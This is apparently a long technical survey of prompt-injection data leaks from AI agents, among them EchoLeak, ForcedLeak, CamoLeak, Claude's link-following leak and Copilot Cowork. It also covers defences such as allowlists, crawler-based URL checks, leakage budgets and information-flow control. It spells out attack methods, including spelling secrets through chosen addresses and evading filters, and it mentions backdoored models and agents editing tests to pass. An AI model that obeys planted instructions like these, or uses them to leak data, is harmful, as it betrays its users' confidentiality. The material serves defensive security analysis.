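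Later leaks got past such policies. EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, again affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how one email could start the leak. An employee receives the email and later asks Copilot a question about her work. Copilot retrieves the email while looking for an answer, and instructions planted in the email make it put confidential information in the address of an image, without the employee clicking anything.

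Microsoft had three protections in place. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but the attacker had worded the email as an ordinary business request to a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one of the ways to write a link in Markdown. The CSP blocked images from the attacker's site but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request, so the browser's request reached the attacker through Teams.

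The link filter depended on how the hijacked model wrote its answer, while the CSP didn't. The CSP failed for the same reason a network allowlist fails when it includes a forwarding service. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the disclosure, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

ForcedLeak was a vulnerability in the AI agents of Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records. Many businesses have a Salesforce form on their websites where anyone can leave contact details. Researchers at Noma Security put instructions in such a form, and the agent followed them when an employee later asked about the new contact. Salesforce had a content security policy (CSP) to block images from untrusted sites, but Willison (2025) explains that the policy still listed as trusted a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain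 and received the customer data. An attacker could have bought the domain cheaply, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

In that case the browser matched the domain correctly, but the domain had a new owner. Salesforce recovered it and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, began blocking its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The new rule needs the same upkeep as the CSP, so one overlooked domain could defeat both.

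A year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis disclosed another leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, through its search page. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained search text that Copilot treated as instructions. One click made Copilot search the victim's mail and put the title of an email in an image address. Even a title can be valuable, because some contain login codes.

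Microsoft had two rules that should have stopped the image. One turned any image code in the answer into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already sent the request. The other rule, the content security policy (CSP), allowed requests to Bing. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches it using Bing's own servers, so it passed the data on. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to The Next Web, and has since fixed it.

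The late clean-up is another failure of complete mediation, because the request was sent before the check ran. The second failure repeats EchoLeak with a different Microsoft service. Varonis advises companies to treat any allowed domain that fetches URLs for its users as a possible route for leaking data, and to clean up answers as the browser displays them.

An allowed site can also store the data instead of forwarding it. The email program Superhuman had a CSP that allowed images from docs.google.com, where Google also hosts its online forms. A form there can save data contained in a web address, so a hijacked assistant was able to submit the contents of dozens of emails to an attacker's form (Willison described the case in January 2026). Google's coding tool Antigravity limited its browser to a list of domains, but the default list included a site where anyone can set up a page that records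 incoming requests.

Researchers publish the attacks that get through, so we can't tell from this evidence how often a CSP stops a leak. In all four CSP cases, though, the browser correctly enforced the list of allowed destinations, and an attacker who knew about one of those destinations could use it to steal data.

EchoLeak also complicates the case for independent layers. The classifier, the link filter and the CSP failed for unrelated reasons, but one attack got past all three, because an attacker can look for a gap in each layer separately and then use those gaps together.

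### Leaks through the agent's own web tool

If data leaves through an image in the reply, a filter on the reply may catch it, but if the agent sends the data with its own web tool, the reply can look normal. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model they ran on their own computers.

In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The agent's software loaded the page and put its title, description and text into the prompt, which also contained a secret such as an access key. The page included an instruction, presented as a routine check, to send the secret to another address. Lan and colleagues placed the instruction in four parts of the page, loaded the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret either in one request or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total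 of 480 runs.

The agent leaked data in 423 of the attack runs, or 88% (the abstract gives the probability as about 0.89). In 95% of the successful attacks, the reply to the user was harmless, so a check on the reply would have missed the leak. In 120 other runs, which used harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker.

Splitting the secret across several requests made the attack less reliable. According to the figures for each combination, the agent sent data in 99% of the runs that used a single request and 77% of those that used several. Lan and colleagues say that splitting also makes leaks harder for filters to recognise, which is plausible because each piece is short. However, two of their figures for this can't both be right under their definition. They report sensitive data in the first request of 26% of the split attacks but in the first three requests of only 16%, even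 though the first three include the first.

They then tested defences on one version of the attack, in which the page's text asked for the secret in a single request:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to leak | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Markers around text from the web | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 57% | 57% |
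| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious destinations | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist gave the clearest result. The page hijacked the agent in all 30 runs, and the allowlist blocked all 30 requests. But Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain outside the list, so this result was almost certain in advance. They acknowledge that an attacker might get past the list through a trusted site that redirects visitors or one the attacker has taken over.

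The results for the last two filters are harder to interpret. A filter acts on a request the model has already written, so it shouldn't reduce how often the model makes a first attempt. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when something is monitoring it, but they don't describe telling the model about the filter. With 30 runs of one small model, the low numbers of attempts may have another cause.

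The set-up also favoured the attacker, since the secret was already in the prompt and the system prompt gave no security advice. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. They didn't test larger models, which may also have more training against planted instructions, so 88% isn't a good estimate for a current commercial agent.

### Removing images and checking exact addresses

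The simplest defence is to stop displaying whatever causes the request. Amazon stopped displaying links in its business assistant in response to a leak, according to *Trust No AI*, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode may leave images out of replies. The browser makes no request if there is no image to load, and nobody has to maintain a list of domains. The user loses charts, photographs and links to sources, which matter more in a research assistant than in one that explains code.

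OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a less drastic check that the company developed for ordinary use. A separate program, called a crawler, explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to load a page or an image automatically, software compares the full address with the crawler's records. The agent can load the address if it matches exactly. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and lets her decide.

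A domain list allows every address on a listed site, including addresses nobody has used before, so a hijacked agent can make up one that contains the user's data. OpenAI's check allows only addresses that existed independently of the conversation. If the crawler recorded an address before the agent read the user's mail, the address can't contain anything the agent copied from that mail.

This check would probably have stopped all four leaks that got past a CSP. The Teams and Bing addresses were on allowed domains, but they included freshly stolen data, so a crawler wouldn't have seen them. The same is true of the addresses used in the expired Salesforce domain and Google form leaks. The check doesn't depend on knowing which services forward requests, who owns a domain or whether a site has a page that stores data. OpenAI prefers it partly because a link on a trusted site can immediately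 redirect the visitor elsewhere.

The crawler must be kept separate from users, because if it recorded addresses that agents had visited, a first leak could add its own address to the approved set. The check also has to run in every program that loads addresses. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023 but left it out of parts of the Mac and iPhone apps. It also reports that Rehberger found ways around the check until further changes in about August 2025. He doubts that every developer in a large company will know about such a check and use it.

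OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that most attempts to steal data from ChatGPT fail because the agent's training makes it refuse, and that this check handles cases where an attacker has persuaded the agent. It gives no failure rate for either the training or the check. The two should fail for different reasons, because persuading the agent doesn't add a new address to the crawler's records. Like Lockdown Mode, the check doesn't prevent a false summary.

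### How much data a choice of addresses can carry

An approved address can't contain new data, but the agent's choice of address can still reveal something. Suppose an attacker publishes 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, and waits for the crawler to record them. An ordinary blog may already have that many recorded pages. The attacker then plants instructions that tell an agent to spell out a secret by visiting the matching pages in sequence. Every request matches the records, and the attacker reads the secret from his server's log. Rehberger described this trick in 2023, and according to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's technical paper on the new check also acknowledges it.

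The same idea has worked against an image check at GitHub, where programmers store code. GitHub displays outside images only through its own server, and only from addresses it has signed. An agent can't forge the signature, so the researcher in Legit Security's *CamoLeak* obtained a signed address for each letter and symbol in advance. Instructions he hid in a proposed code change then made GitHub's Copilot Chat spell out private text as a row of invisible images. GitHub fixed the leak in August 2025 by removing all images from Copilot Chat.

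The amount of data each fetch can send out depends on the number of approved addresses. Choosing between two addresses conveys one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing among N addresses conveys log₂ N bits, so sending a secret of b bits takes b / log₂ N fetches, rounded up.

If the attacker publishes pages at 36 addresses, each fetch conveys about 5.2 bits, so sending an access key with 128 random bits takes 25 fetches. With 4,096 addresses, each fetch conveys 12 bits, and the key takes 11 fetches. Doubling the number of addresses adds only one bit per fetch, so the attacker has to square the number of addresses to halve the number of fetches.

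The check protects documents far better than it protects codes and keys, because short secrets take far fewer fetches to leak. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so leaking it takes four fetches with 36 addresses to choose from, or two with 4,096. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company plans to buy a rival, takes one. Spelling out a 10,000-character contract one character at a time would take about 10,000 fetches, whereas an ordinary leaking address, which has the text written into it, can carry a long passage in a single request.

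Rehberger suggests two ways to reduce the remaining leakage. The agent's software could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit sends no request, or it could refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Either would interfere with spelling out data, since most words and keys repeat some characters. He also points out that requests may arrive out of order, which scrambles the message.

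An attacker can adapt his code to these limits, however. If he can use each address only once but still sees the order, he has 36 choices for the first fetch, 35 for the second, and so on. If the order is lost, he learns only which addresses the agent visited. The number of fetches he needs for a 128-bit key is then:

| Approved addresses | Repeats allowed | No repeats, order known | No repeats, order lost |
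|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 25 | 30 | Impossible: 36 bits at most |
| 4,096 | 11 | 11 | 14 |

A ban on fetching the same page twice adds only five fetches for an attacker who has 36 pages and can see the order of the fetches. If he can't see the order, the ban makes it impossible to steal the whole key in one session. But if he has 4,096 pages, the two limits together add only three fetches, because he rarely needs to use any page twice. These figures are minimums and assume an efficient code that the agent applies without error. A ban on repeats hinders plain spelling more, and most planted instructions would probably use plain spelling.

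Legit Security's researcher avoided caching by having Copilot add a random number to the end of each signed address, so each request looked new. GitHub's server still accepted the altered addresses, which a check for an exact match would have rejected.

A cap on the total number of fetches is more predictable. Anthropic's web-fetch tool for developers has a setting for this, and an example that Willison quotes uses a limit of five. Five fetches can convey about 26 bits if each chooses among 36 addresses, or 60 bits if each chooses among 4,096. Either amount is too small for a 128-bit key but enough for a login code. An attacker could still collect the key over five sessions in the first case or three in the second, if the key stays the same and he can hijack the agent each time. A cap that low would also rule out most research tasks.

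The agent's mistakes give some further protection. If a hijacked model picks the right page 98% of the time, it gets all 25 right in only about 60% of attempts. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, so this protection, like a sandbox, may weaken as models improve. The loss is small, though, because even a more capable agent can't put more than log₂ N bits into one choice.

### The web-fetch leak in Claude

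In a leak reported in July 2026, the attacker could add to the approved addresses during the conversation. Claude's chat app can search the web and fetch pages, and it may remember facts about the user from earlier chats. To prevent leaks, Anthropic let the fetching tool open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that the search tool had returned. If planted text told Claude to add the user's answers to an address and visit it, the software would block the request.

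Willison (2026) describes the exception that Ayush Paul found. The tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul set up a website with instructions for AI assistants to find their user's profile one letter at a time. Each page had links for the possible next letters, and Claude followed them until it had spelled out the answer. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to spot. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

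The leak was slow, because a choice among 26 letters conveys about 4.7 bits, but personal details are short. Paul also avoided most of the problems of spelling with a fixed set of pages. He didn't have to wait for a crawler, and his server could offer new links on every page. Claude therefore didn't need to visit an address twice, so caching and a ban on repeat visits would have made little difference. The letters stayed in order because Claude had to open one page before it could see the links to the next.

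The software enforced its rule correctly, but the rule let an untrusted page approve further addresses. This is a milder version of a policy that the agent can edit, because the attacker supplied new entries for the list and the agent only had to choose among them. OpenAI's crawler may also record an attacker's pages, but it does so separately from the conversation, so the attacker can't add a page in response to what the agent has just revealed.

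Anthropic's developer documentation had disclosed this exception in September 2025, saying that the tool could open addresses from earlier fetches. It warned that some risk remained and recommended using the tool only in trusted settings or with data that wasn't sensitive (Willison quoted it at the time). Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and did not pay him a reward. It then removed the tool's ability to follow links from fetched pages.

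The fix makes browsing less convenient, because Claude can no longer go from one page to another unless the user or a search supplies the address. Claude can still choose among search results, so an attacker who got enough of his pages into those results could presumably still leak data through which ones Claude opens, but the set of pages would be limited and he would have less control over it.

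Developers who use the tool in their own products can create a similar gap. According to the documentation that Willison quoted, the tool also approves addresses in user messages, on the assumption that the user wrote them. Many applications build those messages automatically and paste in emails or documents from strangers. An attacker could put 36 addresses in a single email, and the tool would approve them all.

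## Allowed tool calls as a way out, and harm that needs no leak

An agent that can open only approved web addresses can still leak information through its choice of address. This is one case of an old problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and blocks its access to everything else. The program can still harm the customer by doing its job badly or by passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

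A hijacked email assistant is in much the same position as that program, with the attacker in place of the owner. The assistant has the user's mail because it needs the mail to work, and its tools have effects that other people can see.

### Signals through permitted actions

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as sending the owner a message or saving the data in a file he can open. Others use actions the customer can't reasonably forbid. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, for example, so the program can encode data in the amount it charges. It can also switch between heavy and light use of the computer, so that a second program can read the data from changes in the computer's speed.

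Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the program can't call any other program. He considered this impractical, and an agent that can't call tools is only a chatbot. Once the rules allow an action whose effects an attacker can observe, the attacker can receive data through it.

An overt leak puts private text in a permitted field, such as the description of a calendar event, where any reader can recognise it. A covert channel hides the data in something that looks ordinary, for example in invisible characters or a prearranged choice between "begin" and "start". Lampson used the term only for channels not meant for communication, such as the machine's speed, but newer work also uses it for data hidden inside a message. An agent can also signal without using the content, by sending three messages instead of two or waiting five minutes before it replies. A filter that searches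 messages for known secrets might catch the overt leak but would miss the rest.

Lampson's remedy for the bill was to let the customer calculate it from the owner's published prices, so that the program cannot influence the amount. He called this masking. Where masking is too burdensome, he suggested accepting some leakage and limiting how much data the channel can carry. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close channels like the bill with little sacrifice, but that closing the covert ones seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance.

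### Who can observe each call

Whether a permitted call can leak data to an attacker depends on who can see its effects.

| Permitted call | Who normally sees it | When an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | The search company | He runs a service that receives the query, or the tool also opens pages on his site |
| Calendar invitation | The people invited, and anyone who can view the calendar | He is one of them |
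| Comment on a shared page | Everyone with access to the page | The page is public or has outside guests |
| Message to the user's own inbox | The user | Her mail program contacts his server when she opens the message |

An attacker can't normally read a search company's logs, so private words in a query reach the company but not the attacker. However, many agents send queries to more than one company. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that retrieval tools often have broad outbound access and routinely send requests to outside documentation and search services. It describes an attack in which someone tampers with the model's training so that it collects what the user said earlier in the session and sends it out through ordinary retrieval calls. Training a model to resist planted text wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't use any. Lampson required a confined program to keep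 no memory between calls, and an agent that remembers its sessions breaks that rule by design.

A calendar invitation can carry private text in its title or description, but its time alone can also leak information. A working week of five eight-hour days has 80 half-hour slots. By the same calculation as for approved addresses, choosing one conveys about 6.3 bits, so four invitations can carry a six-digit login code. This works even if the attacker sees only when the user is busy. The attacker could also send the invitation and read the assistant's answer, since accepting, declining and answering "maybe" are three different signals.

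Masking works well for this call. If the user picks the time and ordinary software fills in a standard title, the assistant cannot encode information in either. If the assistant chooses between three times the user proposed, its choice conveys at most 1.6 bits per invitation.

A comment's audience can change after the agent writes it, so OpenAI's ranking of write actions by who can see the result is hard to apply to a page that someone may later share with a contractor. An agent can also change the audience without writing anything. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) notes that an agent reorganising folders can move sensitive files to where more people can open them. A rule on recipients wouldn't detect this, because a file move has no recipient.

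### Mail to oneself in Copilot Cowork

Microsoft treated messages from Copilot Cowork to its own user as safe, but emails to the user's inbox could leak data through outside images. Microsoft's instructions say that Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in the chat program Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that Cowork did not ask before sending the user an email or a Teams message, and that the user could not change this.

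In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user adds a skill (a file of instructions) that she found online. An attacker wrote five of its 81 lines. When she asks Cowork to review her week's work, the skill leads it to get download links for her recent files and send her a Teams message with the links hidden in image addresses. The attacker receives the links when she opens the message. Cowork's record of the task shows that it sent a message, but not what the message contained.

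The attack worked in all five trials, but an attack that works only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of doing that. PromptArmor first let Microsoft's software choose between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The same text also worked when the tester selected Opus 4.7, the more advanced model, which searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. PromptArmor sells monitoring of such risks, so it has an interest in finding them.

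Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork claims that the approval system ensures that "no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". Yet once a user opens a message sent to herself, the leak of the links can't be undone, even if she deletes the message. The approval rule was based on the recipient, so it missed the leak, which depended on what Teams did to display the message.

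PromptArmor suggests that administrators turn off downloads for sensitive sites, so that there are no such links to steal. This leaves the channel itself open, and users can then open those files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel.

### Tests of an agent's web tool

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, measured how often different models leak data through a permitted web tool. Their agent could search a company's internal documents and fetch web pages. The user asked it to summarise a blog post that contained instructions in white text on a white background. The instructions were to find a secret about "Project Alpha" in the internal documents, add it to a web address and visit that address.

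The researchers wrote the instructions in 89 ways, many based on tricks that had been public since 2023, and made 12 versions of each, including the original. Every model therefore faced 1,068 attacks, each of them once, with no defence except its own training. They tested 28 models, including these:

| Model | Maker | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 72.4% |
| Mercury | Inception | 29.1% |
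| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 6.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | xAI | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | DeepSeek | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | OpenAI | 0.0% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 0.0% |

The tool's permissions were the same in every test, so the differences come from the models. In the earlier formula, the leak was a permitted goal, and its chance of success, h, ranged from zero to nearly three in four. Parameter count, a rough measure of model size, had no clear relation to the result. Rall and colleagues say that models from the same maker generally had similar results, though xAI's ranged from 4.5% to 72.4%.

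They attribute OpenAI's low figures to its training in the instruction hierarchy, but didn't test that explanation. A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. To succeed, the model had to find the secret, build the address and make the request, and a small model may have failed at one of these steps. Disguising the instructions made them less effective on average, and the binary version probably failed because no model could decode it.

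A score of zero also doesn't mean that a model is safe. If the 1,068 attacks were a random sample of those it will meet, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, and real attackers don't choose their attacks at random. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these stock texts, while the newer Opus 4.7 obeyed PromptArmor's text, which was written for that product and placed in a file the agent had reason to trust. The two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

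Although it was called "web search", the agent's tool could open any address, which let it send the secret directly to the attacker's server. A tool that only sent words to a search engine would have blocked this attack whatever the model did. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* recommends putting policy checks between the agent and its tools. Such a check would have to examine the address to stop this attack, because fetching web pages was a normal part of the task.

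### A leakage budget for each destination

Lampson's easier alternative was to limit how much a channel can carry. Metere (2026) tries to do this for agents in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. All outgoing text passes through a series of checks that remove likely hiding places, for example by deleting invisible characters and replacing synonyms with a standard word. Another check estimates how many hidden bits each message could hold and adds the estimate to a ledger that keeps a separate total for each destination.

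The ledger works like a bucket of tokens, each worth one bit, that refills at a fixed rate. A string of n random-looking characters in base64, a common way of writing data as text, can hold up to 6n bits. A message with 22 such characters therefore uses 132 tokens, whether they are an access key or a harmless reference number. When the bucket is empty, the software delays or cancels suspicious messages.

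If the bucket holds B tokens and gains r an hour, an attacker can receive at most B + rT bits in T hours, as long as the estimates are never too low. With a bucket of 40 tokens that gains four an hour, leaking a 128-bit key takes 22 hours. But the limit applies to each destination separately, so an attacker who can read five destinations can collect up to 200 bits immediately, which is enough for the whole key.

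To test the system, Metere wrote programs that hide random bits in messages, and others that try to recover them after the checks have run. He measures the remaining leak as the mutual information between the hidden bit X and the recovered bit Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is how often each pair of values occurs, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each value occurs on its own. The result is one bit if the receiver always recovers X and zero if he does no better than guessing.

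With every check switched on, nothing leaked through text in any of the tests. The default settings reduced the leak by 60.2% on average. They closed five text channels completely but left four at full capacity (extra spaces, repeated punctuation, synonyms and base64), though the software flagged those four every time. The average covers eleven channels, but the published results give default figures for only nine, and those average 55.6%. The default is weaker because the stricter checks can alter or block honest messages. Metere doesn't report how often they do.

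These results need independent confirmation. Metere is the sole author, works for the company whose product includes the system, and wrote all fifteen hiding methods he tested it on. Each text channel had only 20 trials. The tests also cover the system as a whole, so they don't show how much the ledger contributes. The paper describes some ways around the system. For example, the image filter destroys data in the two lowest bits of each colour value, but an attacker who hides data in the third-lowest bit can recover all of it.

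Metere also accepts that one bit always leaks, because the agent can choose whether to send a message. An agent that makes this choice once an hour can convey a six-digit login code in 20 hours.

A more basic limit is that the ledger counts only hidden bits. If an assistant tells a permitted contact in plain English that the company plans to buy a rival, it hasn't hidden anything, so the ledger would probably record little or no leakage. Another check blocks passwords, keys and data that the organisation has tagged as sensitive, but it might miss a paraphrase. A leakage budget therefore suits keys and codes, which lose their value if a few characters are missing, but does little to protect a secret that fits in an ordinary sentence.

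### Harm without a leak

Besides leaking data, a program can injure its customer by not doing what its owner advertised. Lampson set this problem aside and saw no general technical solution to it short of certifying the program. He noted that the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

That consolation is weaker for someone who uses an agent. A user who asks for a summary of a contract because she has no time to read it is unlikely to check the summary against the contract. If the summary leaves out the penalty clause, she may not learn of the clause until the other side invokes it.

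Even total isolation wouldn't protect the user, because an agent cut off from every other program still has to give her an answer, and that answer can be false. A rule limiting where the agent can send messages doesn't check whether they are true either, so it could block the forged request to the accounts department only by blocking honest ones too.

Sabotaging code may not require sending data anywhere. Suppose planted text leads a coding agent to weaken a password check while it repairs a login page. The agent writes only to the project folder, as its permissions allow. If it also edits the tests to accept the weaker check, they will pass.

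Other harmful actions are of a kind the user has authorised. Copilot Cowork can decline meetings, edit documents and create rules that sort incoming mail. A hijacked agent could use such a rule to move a bank's warnings to a folder the user never opens. PromptArmor accordingly describes the danger to Cowork's users as one of integrity as well as confidentiality. The same damage can happen without an attacker because, as Microsoft warns, Cowork might misinterpret ambiguous or overly broad instructions.

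### Undo, spending caps and delay

If software can't tell a harmful action from an honest one, it can still limit the damage. A spending cap does this most predictably. If an agent can spend at most 200 dollars a day and someone checks the account every week, a hijack can cost at most 1,400 dollars before anyone notices. The cap doesn't change the attacker's chance of success, h, but it limits how much he can take. It has to apply to total spending, because an attacker can get around a limit on single payments by making many small ones.

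Willison gives similar advice for coding agents, which often have access to cloud accounts. He recommends that any keys the agents can read belong to accounts that have strict spending limits and are separate from the systems customers use. Administrators can also cap how many files an agent changes in an hour or how many people it writes to.

A user can undo changes to stored data if the agent can't delete the earlier versions. Cowork can't delete files or folders in Microsoft's file stores, but it can edit them, so a user needs the earlier version of a document to reverse a bad edit. Delay helps with actions that nobody can undo. If the payment software holds each transfer for a day, the user has a day to cancel it.

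| Harm | Undo | Cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates | Limits the total | Gives time to cancel |
| Overwritten files | Yes, if earlier versions survive | Limits how many | Little use if versions survive |
| Sabotaged code | Yes, until someone runs or releases it | Little use, since one line may be enough | Gives time for review before release |
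| Forged message to a colleague | Rarely, once he has acted on it | Limits how many people receive it | Gives time to stop it |
| False summary | No | No | No |

Undoing or delaying an action only helps if someone notices the problem, so both protections can fail together. If the user relies on the same assistant for her daily briefing, a hijacked assistant can make a payment and leave it out of the briefing. The payment software should therefore send the notice of a pending payment itself, through a channel the assistant can't edit.

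Unattended work makes this harder. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, the agent may ask for a recurring task's approvals when the user sets up the task, so that it can later run without her. There may then be nobody watching during the day when she could still cancel a transfer. A cap still works, but the loss grows each day until somebody checks.

These measures don't correct a user's false belief, but they can limit some of what she does because of it, for example by applying the same cap and delay to a payment she approves after reading a false summary. Microsoft advises against using Cowork for tasks that need guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings. Software can make that review easier by copying the relevant passage directly from the contract and displaying it beside the summary. A hijacked model couldn't change the passage's wording, but if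 it chose which passage to display, it could still leave out the penalty clause.

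## Permissions that depend on where data came from

Spending caps and delays limit the damage from an action that software has already allowed. Refusing the attacker's actions in the first place would be better, but a tool call often doesn't contain enough information to distinguish them from the user's. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise today's messages about the budget and send the summary to her manager. The assistant needs the sending tool for this, but if it follows a planted instruction, it can use the same tool to send a private file to the attacker. A list of allowed tools would permit both emails.

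A limit on recipients would distinguish between those two emails, but sometimes the calls are identical. For example, the head of accounts and a stranger might write identically worded messages asking the assistant to mark an invoice as approved. The model reads the same text and writes the same call in both cases, so a deterministic check that uses only the text, the call and the user's request must allow both or refuse both. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses this argument to show that a defence needs information from outside the model, such as a record of who wrote each message.

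Software can keep that record by tracking the origin of every value the agent handles. A rule can then allow the assistant to send mail except when a stranger's text determined the recipient. In the earlier formula, this makes theft through the sending tool a blocked goal instead of a permitted one, while the user can still use the tool.

### Labels and noninterference

Security researchers call this information-flow control and have worked on it since the 1970s. Software attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to anything made from it.

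An integrity label records whether data is trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both kinds is untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, either by marking it public or secret or by listing the permitted readers. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) combine such lists by keeping only the people who appear on all of them. If Ana sent her message to the user and the manager, and Ben sent his to the user alone, only the user may read a summary of both.

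The strictest rule in this field is noninterference, which requires that a change in secret data make no difference to anything an outsider can observe. Suppose the email assistant were run on two mailboxes that differ only in their private messages. It would break the rule if the attacker received one more email in the second run, or the same emails in a different order. A matching rule for integrity requires that a change in a stranger's text make no difference to any trusted action.

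Noninterference would rule out many of the covert channels in Lampson's confinement problem, such as revealing a secret through the choice of calendar slot. But Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents. Once an agent had used a tool that might read secrets, it could no longer use any tool whose effects outsiders can see. For example, the assistant couldn't answer a customer after opening a private message.

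They settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which stops the agent from copying secret data into anything an unauthorised person can read. An attacker may still learn something from the choice, order and timing of the agent's actions.

### CaMeL and the budget summary

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues built these labels into an agent design called CaMeL. It gives two language models different powers, as Willison proposed in 2023. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Willison's proposal keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the parts work together.

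The first model, the planner, receives the user's request but none of her mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the budget request, the program might fetch today's messages, get a summary of the relevant ones, look up the manager's address in the company directory and send the summary to that address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them in variables, each with a record of its sources and permitted readers. The planner has already finished, so nothing in the messages can make it add a step.

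The interpreter gets the summary by passing the messages to the second model, which has no tools. One message might contain an instruction to send a private file to an outside address. The model can't do that, but the instruction can still change what it writes. The interpreter stores the summary in another variable and labels it with the sources of everything that went into it.

Before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a policy, which in CaMeL is a Python function. The function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for the email tool might require that the address come from the user or the directory, and that the recipient be allowed to read the text.

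Under the second condition, the policy would block the email that the user asked for, because Ben wrote only to the user and the manager therefore isn't a permitted reader of the summary. Costa and colleagues point out that a designer can drop the check on readers for calls that only trusted data influenced, because the user presumably intended those transfers. This exception covers the budget summary only if the designer applies the trust test just to the choice of tool and recipient, since the summary's text comes from untrusted mail.

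The attempt to steal the private file now fails because the plan has no step that opens the file, and the forged request fails because no step writes to accounts. The false summary still succeeds and may do more harm than before, because if the planted text makes the second model leave out an overspend, the assistant will send the misleading summary to the manager in the user's name.

CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, and that a value can move between steps only as the policies for its labels allow. Untrusted text can still change the value within those limits.

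*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the collection of tasks and attacks that Ji and colleagues also used, while keeping task performance comparable. But the agent has to make an extra model call whenever it needs to read something, and somebody has to write policies for its tools.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because several of its features make programs hard to analyse before they run and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It proposes a simpler language designed for security. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole plan before any step runs. Both changes would lower q, the chance that the enforcement fails.

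CaMeL also needs tools whose names and arguments describe their effects, because a policy could check little in a plan made of mouse clicks. Christodorescu and colleagues call this requirement a key assumption of both CaMeL and FIDES, a similar system.

### FIDES and the ordinary agent loop

CaMeL's planner must write its program before it reads any data. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one action at a time. FIDES updates the labels as the loop runs.

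In an ordinary agent that labels its data, a single message from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted, because software can't tell which earlier words influenced the model's next tool call. The agent then loses access to any tool that requires a trusted decision. To postpone this, FIDES takes any tool result whose label is more restrictive than the conversation's, stores it in a variable, and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a second model, which has no tools, process its contents. It can also open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the more restrictive label.

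Each call must pass two kinds of policy. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The second allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A policy can also treat a call's arguments differently, for example by requiring a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body.

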